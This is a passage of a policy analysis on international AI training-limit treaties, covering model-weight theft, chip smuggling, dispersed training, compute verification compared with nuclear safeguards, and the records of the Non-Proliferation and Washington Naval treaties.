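In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation described 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing staff to exploiting flaws in the software that runs the model. Nobody can measure how often such theft happens, since a company may not notice it or may prefer not to admit it. A tiered treaty would make theft more tempting. It would be the quickest way to catch up for a government that may not train a frontier model and can't buy the chips for one, and the upper tier would keep producing new models worth stealing.

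### Smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips

Copying models through distillation helps most with post-training, but Chinese companies need chips for the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that blocking distillation would affect intermediate releases soonest, while limits on remote computing would have a major impact on those pre-training runs.

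The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s in one data centre, running at half speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 17 days. In practice, the chips went to many buyers. The width of the estimate matters more for a treaty, because it shows how little outsiders know about where chips end up.

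A Chinese company can train on American chips more simply by renting them in a foreign data centre than by importing them. This was an important gap in the export controls until 19 November 2026, when a US rule began requiring data centres abroad to get a licence before providing large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China and some other countries. Some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

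According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing capacity, and Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. SBS reports that the company has already pulled out of a $150 million deal for Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in Indonesia. It is now looking for capacity in Europe, which shows why one country's controls are easier to avoid than an agreement among all the main suppliers.

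Chinese chips can't yet fill the gap. In December 2025, McGuire forecast that Huawei's AI chips would provide about 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2026. This appears to be the source of the common claim that China makes about 4% as much AI compute as the United States. But the forecast compares only one company from each country, and Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan. It also covers a year's production, not the chips that Chinese companies already own, rent or smuggle. McGuire argues for export controls, and a low figure supports that case.

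The forecast is still consistent with what Chinese companies report. Moonshot has concluded that computing capacity inside China could not replace what it rents abroad. China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the best production equipment because of American export restrictions. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

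Even if the 4% figure is right, its importance depends on the treaty. It would be a serious handicap for a country trying to match the largest American training runs, but would matter little under a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, because a country could break that limit with far fewer chips.

### Training spread over many sites

Chips in an ordinary training run exchange updates to the model after every step, which requires very fast connections and favours housing them in a single large building. Newer methods need less communication because each site trains its own copy of the model for perhaps hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes and continue. This wastes some compute but works over the internet.

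In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect used this approach to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (short pieces of text), with machines on three continents. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or about one-seventeenth of 10²⁴. Two years later, larger runs are probably possible.

The same methods could connect many clusters that are each small enough to escape monitoring. If coordination caused no losses, twenty-four clusters of sixteen H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, while one cluster would need two years. At 2025 prices, the chips for all twenty-four would cost about $12 million. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in a year would take 200 clusters and $100 million, which a government or a rich company could easily afford.

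Limited memory adds to the difficulty of training a model across small, dispersed clusters. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and standard training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, so a cluster of that size could hold a model of at most 80 billion parameters, compared with 750 billion for GLM-5.4. Developers could split one model across several sites, but those sites would then have to communicate much more. Dispersed training is currently further from the frontier than any other channel through which capability spreads, but it would be the most useful for evading a chip limit.

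### What keeps the followers behind

Despite this, no follower has taken the lead for long, if at all. Copying brings a developer close to the leader's last model but does not provide the next one. By Epoch's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, as American companies released newer models.

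The rising cost of frontier computing clusters also holds followers back. If Belfield is right that a frontier cluster could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, very few companies will be able to build one, even if the methods spread widely. American companies also now use AI to help develop new models, which may help the leaders move faster. CFR gives this as a reason the gap with China may be widening.

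Past lags are a poor guide to the length of the next one. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of one set of machine-learning puzzles, found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. After OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek produced a capable open reasoning model in four months, though it didn't fully catch up. Followers seem to move fastest when the leader has changed its method in a way they can easily imitate.

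### The pace of nuclear spread

Nuclear weapons spread much more slowly. The United States tested one in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Israel probably had a usable weapon by 1967, though it has never confirmed this. India tested a device in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. South Africa built a few bombs and later dismantled them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, more than eighty years after the first test.

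In 1963, President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. At the end of the 1970s there were about seven. Forecasters at the time mostly counted countries that could build a bomb, and many of those countries decided not to. Historians disagree about how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty contributed to that restraint.

This record is a reason for caution about predicting rapid spread. But AI has far more everyday uses than a bomb and, as Toner points out, an existing ability quickly becomes cheaper to match. The Soviet Union had spies in the American bomb project and based its first weapon on the stolen design, but it still had to build reactors and produce its own plutonium, which helped keep it four years behind. A government that stole a finished AI model would need chips to run it but would not have to train it.

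### Which treaty suffers more from fast diffusion

Fast diffusion does more damage to a tiered treaty than to a total prohibition, because upper-tier companies would keep training better models and selling access to them, and the lower tier could copy those models. If the lower tier stayed seven months behind anyway, its governments would have given up their own frontier industry for very little, and the upper tier would have gained only a short delay. Chip controls would slow large training runs in the lower tier, but they would not stop distillation or theft. The upper tier could protect its models by selling access to fewer people, but that would remove one of the main benefits it could offer the lower tier.

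A total prohibition would prevent most copying, because nobody would legally be producing stronger models that could be published, queried or stolen. But it is more vulnerable than a tiered treaty to independent gains in efficiency. A tiered treaty can raise its threshold and still preserve some of the gap, whereas a prohibition has to keep lowering its threshold and fails if even one violation succeeds.

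The comparison therefore depends on how much of the followers' progress is their own. The American measures of late 2026 are a useful test because they restrict distillation and rented computing at about the same time. If Chinese models are a year or more behind on unpublished tests by the end of 2027, much of their progress depended on access to American models and chips, and a treaty that controlled access could hold the lower tier back. If they are still seven or eight months behind, the controls may have failed, or the developers may not have needed what they blocked.

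To tell these apart, researchers would have to measure compute as well as lag. They could record each year how many FLOP a developer needs to reach a fixed level of ability, such as GPT-5's, without help from a stronger model. If that number fell by a factor of about three a year, countries in a prohibition treaty would have time to adjust its limits, but if it fell by a factor of 16 to 60, countries under either treaty would have to control training runs that soon needed only a few dozen chips.

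## Whether compliance with training limits can be checked

Governments will hesitate to give up frontier training unless they can tell whether their rivals have done the same. Supporters of a treaty often cite nuclear safeguards as evidence that inspectors can police a dangerous technology. Those safeguards set a demanding standard, but they have missed several secret programmes.

### How nuclear inspectors work

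The IAEA starts with bookkeeping. Each plant lists its nuclear material by type, form, quantity and location, and inspectors count items and take measurements to check the list. For each accounting period, they then calculate how much is missing:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

The gap between recorded and measured nuclear material is rarely exactly zero, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes. Inspectors investigate when the gap is too large for these causes to explain.

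The International Atomic Energy Agency defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which someone could make a bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion. The agency aims to detect the loss of that much within about a month if the material is nearly ready for use in a bomb, and within a year if it still needs enriching.

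Accounting for all the plutonium at a large plant is difficult. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year from spent fuel. A measurement error of 1% would amount to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, cameras and continuous monitoring.

Bookkeeping also can't reveal material that a government never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme for years, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. In response, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it declare much more, including research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. They also admit inspectors to more places at short notice and let them wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. The protocol is voluntary, and some states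 with nuclear programmes have refused it.

IAEA inspectors have had successes, such as finding in 1992 that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. But an exile group publicly exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Libya gave up a secret programme in 2003 after talks with Britain and the United States. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. The IAEA now judges each country as a whole. Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that its analysts compare what the government declares with what inspectors find and with outside information, such as news reports and trade data.

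### What AI inspectors would have to establish

Baker and colleagues, in a paper for the RAND Corporation, divide verification into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm: the training runs a developer declares happened as described, those runs obeyed the rules, the developer's known chips did nothing else of importance, and there are no hidden chips. A cheater would exploit whichever claim the inspectors were worst at checking, so excellent monitoring of declared sites is of little use if hidden ones are easy to run.

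Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four claims. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A cheat who got past one layer might still be caught by another. But the layers are less independent for hidden chips, because most of the technical methods work only on equipment that somebody has already found or tracked.

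In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that governments could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres but could do so after five years of serious effort, counted from when that effort begins. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic and included rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training across scattered sites.

### Finding and counting the chips

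Governments can already find the largest data centres. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) pointed out that companies announce them and that one H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of these chips needs as much power as a town. He was unsure whether governments could find smaller sites.

For those, the MIRI draft combines compulsory registration, sales records, electricity monitoring, tips from staff, intelligence and challenge inspections. All of these methods exist, but a complete count of a country's AI chips would be new. Police could enforce registration on their own citizens, but Scher admits that showing a foreign government they had done so would be much harder.

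New chips should be easier to track. Scher estimates, speculatively, that about three factories make all the main processors for AI chips. Inspectors could record every chip that left those factories. Auditors would then check random samples, as in Belfield's chip registry. Baker and colleagues propose tracking the samples from manufacture to destruction with the help of cameras. The system is still a proposal, although it uses fairly ordinary technology, and it would not account for chips already sold or smuggled.

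Krawec rates the feasibility of compulsory hardware lists, the equivalent of the IAEA's inventories, as low for now because no international body can demand them. She considers a public database of news, patents and shipping records much easier, since independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Such a database might reveal a large project, but it would be poor evidence of what the project was doing.

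Inspecting a declared site needs little new technology, and the main obstacle is getting permission to enter. The IAEA already checks building plans for hidden rooms and uses tamper-evident cameras. Similar checks could confirm that a data centre contains the chips its owner has declared and that nobody has moved them.

### Telling training from use

Counting chips shows a site's computing capacity, but inspectors also need to know how the chips were used. Patterns in power use may distinguish training from inference, though Baker and colleagues consider them too coarse to verify detailed rules. Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic, saying it is very difficult to classify workloads reliably even when nobody is trying to disguise them.

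Another proposal is to make large training runs impractical at sites that are supposed to run existing models. Training needs fast connections between chips, but answering separate requests doesn't. Inspectors could divide a site into groups of, say, 64 chips and allow only slow connections between the groups. Scher calls this early-stage research and warns that better methods of distributed training could defeat it. Reinforcement learning is a further difficulty because the model spends much of its training generating answers, as it does in ordinary use.

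Inspectors could also repeat parts of a declared run. The developer would keep its code, data and copies of the model from different stages of training. Inspectors would choose a stretch at random, start from the copy at the beginning, repeat the calculations on chips they trusted and compare the result with the copy at the end. Researchers have developed this method, called proof-of-learning, but a dishonest developer may be able to fake the records, so inspectors need extra tests. A perfect match would prove that the declared run took place, but other chips at the site might have been training something else.

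Sensors are meant to help inspectors detect undeclared computing. Inspectors would use measurements of power and other signals to estimate how much computing a site had done, then subtract the declared work, much as nuclear inspectors look for missing material. Baker and colleagues describe this as a proposal with unsolved technical problems, and even a small error could matter. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a 1% error would equal the work of 1,000 chips. At 40% of their top speed, those chips could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month.

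Devices that record network traffic could provide more detail by checking whether the data passing between chips fit the declared work. Simple versions could be added to existing data centres, but recording all the traffic would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment around the chips. Harack and colleagues think monitoring devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy. Baker and colleagues warn that precise monitoring might need one device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions.

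### Security features inside the chips

Two existing features could together let a chip sign a certificate stating which code and data had produced a model. Secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved basic software. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their private data without showing the data to each other.

Parts of this exist as prototypes. Developers have published a limited version of the certificates, and the British government's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing to test a model with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy software group. Everyone in that pilot wanted the test to work, but a treaty would need chips that kept producing accurate reports even when the government holding them wanted the reports falsified.

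Current chips are unlikely to be that secure. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

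Some proposals go further and would have chips block forbidden work, or stop working unless an authority renewed their licence. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues support such controls but concede that some are not ready for use, especially those that require hardware changes. Harack and colleagues expect that new chips with added features would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's computing power.

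### People and intelligence

Whistleblowing, interviews and spying are the most readily available ways to check compliance. Large AI projects involve many people who might talk. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of what their employer has declared, meet inspectors regularly and receive rewards for reporting violations.

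Nobody knows how well this would work in a state that watched its researchers closely. A government could also limit a secret project to a small, loyal team, and such projects will need fewer people as AI takes over more research work. Intelligence agencies can operate without the other side's cooperation, but smaller countries would depend on what powerful ones chose to share.

### An undeclared cluster

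The size of the forbidden training run makes an enormous difference to all these methods. Suppose someone trains a model in secret for six months, or about 15.8 million seconds, on H100s that reach 40% of their top speed. Dividing the training compute by what one chip could do in that time gives the number of chips:

*10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 1.58 × 10⁷) ≈ 16,000 chips*

A 10²⁴ FLOP training run would need about 160 chips. The table compares the two clusters, using the 2025 chip price from the MIRI draft and Scher's comparison with household electricity use. The chips are assumed to have gone missing from a stock of two million, the higher estimate Baker and colleagues cite for Nvidia's H100 shipments in 2024.

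| | 10²⁶ FLOP in six months | 10²⁴ FLOP in six months |
|---|---|---|
| H100s needed | 16,000 | 160 |
| Cost of the chips | $500 million | $5 million |
| Electricity use | 16,000 homes | 160 homes |
| Share of two million chips | 0.8% | 0.008% |
| Random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip | about 370 | about 37,000 |

The last row follows from a simple rule:

*chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − missing share)^(number of checks)*

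In practice, inspectors would need more checks than this, because some chips would be missing for innocent reasons and one unexplained loss would prove little.

The larger cluster is a substantial industrial project that would be difficult to hide from satellites, power companies and suppliers, while the smaller one would fit in an ordinary building. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for thousands of chips working over several months, so their cautious optimism does not apply to a secret cluster of 160. Someone willing to train for longer could use even fewer chips, since doubling the time halves the number needed.

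A lower limit is safer if everyone obeys it, but it is harder to police. Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for extra scrutiny is much easier to check than MIRI's ban above 10²⁴ FLOP because the limit is higher, and a total prohibition could use the higher limit too. A prohibition is also simpler to check in one respect, because any run above the limit is a violation wherever it happens. Under a tiered treaty, inspectors would also have to establish which state was responsible for the run and whether it had permission.

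Drafters could set a legal limit below what inspectors can reliably detect. Many companies would obey it, and whistleblowers might expose some that did not. But each government would have to trust that its rivals were not doing training runs above the legal limit that were too small to detect reliably. If the legal limit were 10²⁴ FLOP and inspectors could reliably detect only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest of these runs could use about 100 times the legal limit.

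### What inspection gives away

A method that reveals cheating may also reveal things a government has good reason to hide. Harack and colleagues apply to AI a trade-off from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is so Rare* (2020). Inspections intrusive enough to reassure the other side may make the inspected country less secure. Saddam Hussein, for example, obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime.

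For AI, the exposure could be worse, because an inspector might be able to copy the model itself. Inspectors might also learn valuable training methods, or the locations of data centres that an enemy could bomb. Baker and colleagues consider disclosing locations less of a problem, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Armed forces that depend on AI may still refuse to disclose where all their chips are.

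Harack and colleagues propose a technical way around the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets. During training, chips or network devices would produce a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the data and code without revealing them. Later, the developer would bring the real data to a neutral data centre that both governments had built and secured together. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the string, run the inspectors' secret tests and release only the results. In April 2026, Harack still argued in *AI Verification* that new tools could check compliance without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

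This would reduce the need to trust inspectors, but both governments would have to trust the equipment. Nobody can fully examine an advanced chip after manufacture without destroying it. Harack and colleagues therefore prefer simple monitoring devices that both sides could build together on older production lines. The governments would also need a way to handle unclear results. Human experts could investigate, but they would need to see more than a simple pass or fail, so the risk of exposure would return.

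The trade-off is also easier to manage with a high training limit. Satellite images, power records and a count of the chips might be enough to rule out an enormous run, and they reveal little about anyone's models. Ruling out a small run could require access to nearly all the work in every data centre. If the limit is low enough, there may be no level of inspection that satisfies the country checking without alarming the country being checked. Harack and colleagues add that an inspection does less harm to the inspected country's security if foreign spies already know what it would reveal.

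### When permitted and forbidden uses look alike

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that a technology is hardest to control when its civilian and military uses look alike and it is used throughout the economy. Both are true of AI. Inspectors must look closely to tell similar uses apart, and when the technology is widespread, they must do so in many places that have nothing to do with weapons, where they will see many unrelated secrets.

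A training limit can apply to civilian and military models alike, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. They would still have to distinguish training from inference and large runs from small ones, which current methods do poorly.

Treaty drafters can also make compliance easier to check by changing how chips are connected and where they are housed. Slow connections between groups of chips would make inference sites physically different from training sites. Moving chips into fewer, larger data centres, as the MIRI draft requires, would give inspectors fewer places to visit. Both measures would inconvenience legitimate users, and neither would help much with chips outside the monitoring system. Harack and colleagues warn that the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so a treaty might eventually have to cover them or limit what they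 can do.

### Is AI harder to check than nuclear material?

It is common to argue that AI is much harder to verify than nuclear weapons. Taking the tasks separately gives a less uniform answer.

| Task | Nuclear material | AI training | Easier to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the controlled item | Measurements leave some material unaccounted for | Chips are separate objects that inspectors can number | AI |
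| Watching production | Many countries mine uranium and several enrich it | Perhaps three factories make the key component | AI |
| Recognising a forbidden use | Inspectors can measure enrichment | The same chips do permitted and forbidden work | Nuclear |
| Finding evidence afterwards | Microscopic traces can remain for years | The operator may be able to delete the records | Nuclear |
| Finding hidden sites | Inspectors have missed several | Large sites are visible, but small ones may not be | Neither |
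| Acting in time | Monthly checks can suffice for the most sensitive material | A known site could break a low limit within days | Nuclear |

The last row is a serious problem for the MIRI draft. Under the assumptions used for the undeclared cluster, a declared data centre with 16,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two days. Monthly visits would be far too infrequent, so inspectors would need to monitor such a site continuously. Scher and colleagues accept this and would give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips at first.

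The advantages of AI in the table are also less likely to last than the nuclear ones. More factories may learn to make advanced chips, and better training methods keep shrinking the runs that inspectors have to find. If training efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given ability will fall by a factor of about 240 during the five years that Harack and colleagues allow for building a verification system. Governments would then need to have slowed research as well, or to have set the limit high enough that prohibited runs were still large enough for inspectors to find.

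The sceptics are right that AI monitoring is currently less developed than nuclear inspection. Nuclear inspectors have tested equipment, trained staff and decades of experience, while much of the equipment for monitoring AI is still under development. But chips are easy to count, and this advantage would be greatest if governments started tracking them soon.

### What a trial would have to show

Governments could test these methods before agreeing on any treaty. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests exercises in which one team tries to evade the checks and another tries to catch it. Baker and colleagues want intelligence agencies or entrants in public competitions to attack the equipment before it is mass-produced.

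A convincing trial would take place in a working data centre, with simulated violations running alongside ordinary jobs. Inspectors would not know when the violations took place or how large they were. The organisers would publish how many the inspectors missed at each size. The trial would need many simulated violations, because a team that caught all 30 in a test could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, be missing nearly one in ten.

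False alarms matter as well. If inspectors checked 10,000 lawful jobs a year and wrongly flagged 1% of them, they would have to resolve 100 false accusations, some between rival powers. The trial should also include a team that tries to use the monitoring equipment to steal models or other secrets. If that team succeeded, governments would have good reason to refuse the equipment even if it caught every violation.

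The hardest test would be finding clusters outside known data centres. A government could set up clusters of different sizes in its own country and ask an independent team to find them, using only the records and access that a treaty would allow. The smallest cluster the team could reliably find would give negotiators a practical lower bound for an enforceable limit. To be useful for an agreement between the United States and China, the trial would eventually need inspectors from both countries and equipment that both had examined.

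## Whether treaties that favour the leading states last

Inspectors can catch violations, but they can't make a government keep accepting worse terms than its rivals. The two best-known unequal arms treaties kept their weaker members for very different lengths of time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which allowed Japan a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States, expired at the end of 1936 because Japan refused to renew it.

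### The nuclear treaty's record

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left. More than 30 countries have explored building nuclear weapons, but only nine have them today.

No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, as CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out. Several tried, including Iraq, Libya and North Korea.

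Some countries have given up nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled its bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent Russia the Soviet weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up. Bell (2023) counts this among the successes of American policy. But Ukraine gave up the weapons after Russia, Britain and the United States promised in 1994 to respect its borders, and Russia has since invaded it. Other governments may well conclude that nuclear weapons would protect them better than a written promise.

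The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely without a vote. The same conference called for a nuclear test ban treaty to be completed by 1996 and for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty on time, but it has never entered into force, and the zone does not exist. The countries without nuclear weapons had given up their best leverage, the chance to let the treaty lapse, in exchange for promises they could not enforce.

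Members review the treaty about every five years, and the conference of April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it, while Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had removed a condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under international safeguards. According to *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!*, published by the Berlin research institute SWP, the war with Iran divided the conference even more than Russia's invasion of Ukraine did.

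The five recognised nuclear powers disagreed about much else, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The deletions included a statement that the treaty's indefinite extension did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure to their resistance as well as the war. The treaty's obligations still apply, and the next review is in 2031.

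### Whether the treaty caused the restraint

Six states built nuclear weapons in the 25 years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force, and four more have done so in the 56 years since, although far more countries now have the necessary industry. The treaty is only one possible cause of this slowdown. During the same years, the superpowers also protected many countries that might otherwise have wanted a bomb, threatened some of them and restricted nuclear exports.

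Comparing a treaty's members with non-members is a misleading way to measure its effect, because countries choose whether to join. Suppose 10 out of 100 countries want a bomb, and half of those 10 will build one whether or not they sign. If 88 of the uninterested countries and 2 of the interested ones sign, 1 of the 90 members and 4 of the 10 non-members will build a bomb. The non-members' rate (40%) is 36 times the members' rate (1.1%), even though the treaty changed nothing.

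Statisticians can try to correct for this by comparing countries with similar industries and similar enemies. But they can't observe how badly each government wanted a bomb, and a government may sign because it has already lost interest, as South Africa did. There are also so few countries outside the treaty, and so few new nuclear powers, that judging one or two cases differently can change the result.

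The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu summarised 13 statistical studies of the treaty and proliferation, which had varied results. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* discusses their summary and examines whether statistics can measure the treaty's effect at all. Doubt is reasonable, because a treaty that also discouraged non-members from proliferating, for instance by making nuclear equipment harder to buy, would look less effective in comparisons of members with non-members than it was.

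There are still good reasons to expect a treaty to have some effect. Governments learn more about their neighbours' plans through inspections and declarations, which makes cheating riskier and abstaining safer. CSIS adds that domestic politics can help keep a government to its promise. But both reasons also apply to treaties with equal terms.

### The treaty as collusion between superpowers

Historians and political scientists have usually described the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty either as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else or as a bargain in which other countries gave up the bomb for nuclear technology and promises of disarmament. In a 2015 article in the Journal of Politics, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that it had to be both. Coercing every country would have been too great a burden on the superpowers. A purely voluntary bargain would have let a few determined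 governments build bombs, and their neighbours would then have wanted them too.

In Coe and Vaynman's account, most governments preferred a world with few nuclear powers to one with many, so they were willing to forgo nuclear weapons if others did. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with the governments that were not. Neither wanted to restrain its own allies while the other armed its allies, so they reached a private understanding to enforce the rule together.

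A hypothetical example shows why cooperation and a small number of resisters both matter. Suppose each superpower would use up to 40 units of resources to keep the number of nuclear powers small, and stopping one country determined to get nuclear weapons takes 10. A superpower acting alone could stop four countries, and two that shared the effort could stop eight. But if each secretly helped the countries the other was trying to stop, the resources needed per country might double, and a superpower acting alone could then stop only two.

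Coe and Vaynman document how the superpowers pressed countries to join the nuclear non-proliferation regime and how they reacted to suspicious nuclear work. They conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation. Their data support the claim that the superpowers cooperated, but their conclusion about the size of the effect rests mainly on their theory.

Until well into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in letting some of its allies have nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers changed their minds after France and China became nuclear powers and more difficult allies. Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, find the theory valuable, and Macdonald calls it convincing. Leopoldo Nuti, a historian who reviewed the article alongside them, gives more weight to the growth of the Soviet arsenal. In his view, once each superpower could devastate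 the other, both needed to stabilise Europe, and for the Soviet Union that meant above all keeping the bomb from West Germany.

Nuti's account better explains the exceptions. Both superpowers enforced the non-proliferation rule except when something else mattered more to them. The Soviet government did not criticise India's nuclear test in 1974, because West Germany had already signed the treaty and a nuclear India might help to balance China. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the United States set aside its objections to Pakistan's bomb programme because it wanted Pakistan's help.

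Many of the countries most able to build a nuclear bomb were American allies. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* describes a long-standing exchange in which the United States promised to defend its partners and they renounced nuclear weapons. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* suggests, based on the history of West Germany between 1954 and 1969, that a protector may also have to threaten to withdraw its protection.

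This part of the arrangement is now weakening. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) names South Korea among the allies reconsidering their options as they lose confidence in American protection. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that rivalry between the United States, China and Russia is also eroding the cooperation the system depended on. An unequal treaty can therefore weaken even if no country leaves, because its members stayed for reasons outside its text.

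### The naval ratio of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty is a purer example of an incumbent freeze, because its tonnage limits fixed the ranking of the great naval powers. It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, and Japan 315,000 tons, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy were allowed 175,000 tons each. With some exceptions, the parties also agreed to build no new battleships for ten years.

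Japan had asked for a ratio of 10:7 with the United States. American codebreakers learned from its diplomatic telegrams that it would settle for 10:6, so the American negotiators held out for that. Japan had good reasons to accept. Its navy took up about a third of the government's budget, and the United States had the shipyards and money to build far more. The treaty also stopped the Americans from adding to their fortifications in Guam and the Philippines, and the British from doing so in Hong Kong. With those bases weak, a smaller Japanese fleet could still dominate its own part of the Pacific.

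The freeze held for battleships, but competition moved to ships the ratio did not cover. The parties could build any number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to eight inches, and all of them began building cruisers close to those limits. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to smaller ships and gave Japan slightly better ratios than before, including equality in submarines.

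Many Japanese naval officers regarded even those terms as a humiliation. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Osachi Hamaguchi, the prime minister whose government had accepted them, and Hamaguchi died the following year. The armed forces gained power, Japan occupied Manchuria, and by 1934 its government was demanding equal limits. Britain and the United States refused. The Washington treaty would continue past the end of 1936 unless a party gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, just in time to end the treaty on the earliest date allowed.

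Japanese designers had begun work that year on the Yamato, a battleship almost twice the size the treaty allowed, which was not completed until December 1941. Because battleships take years to build, the other powers had time to respond.

The treaty still spared five countries an expensive arms race for well over a decade. Resentment of the ratio was only one reason it ended, along with the Depression and the military's growing power in Japanese politics. But the ratio gave the treaty's opponents a grievance that was easy for the public to understand. The treaty lasted only as long as Japan's leaders thought they would do worse without it.

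### Whether only equals reach agreements

In November 2026, Mahmood wrote that past arms control treaties succeeded because they regulated power between equals. If he is right, the United States and China can't expect to agree while one is clearly ahead. He allows one exception, for a weaker country that accepts a disadvantage because it can't win the race. He also claims that two states of unequal strength have never agreed to limit a critical technology in a way that made the leader give up its overall advantage or restricted the other's development. His examples are treaties with identical limits, such as New START and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but less equal agreements are a better test of his claim.

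| Agreement | What it allowed | Why the side with less accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 525,000 tons of battleships for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan | Japan could not afford a race and gained from the limits on bases |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nuclear weapons for five states only | Protection, pressure and fear of neighbours' bombs |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | About 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet launchers for land-based long-range missiles | The United States had more warheads and more bombers |
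| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads each | The limits were equal |

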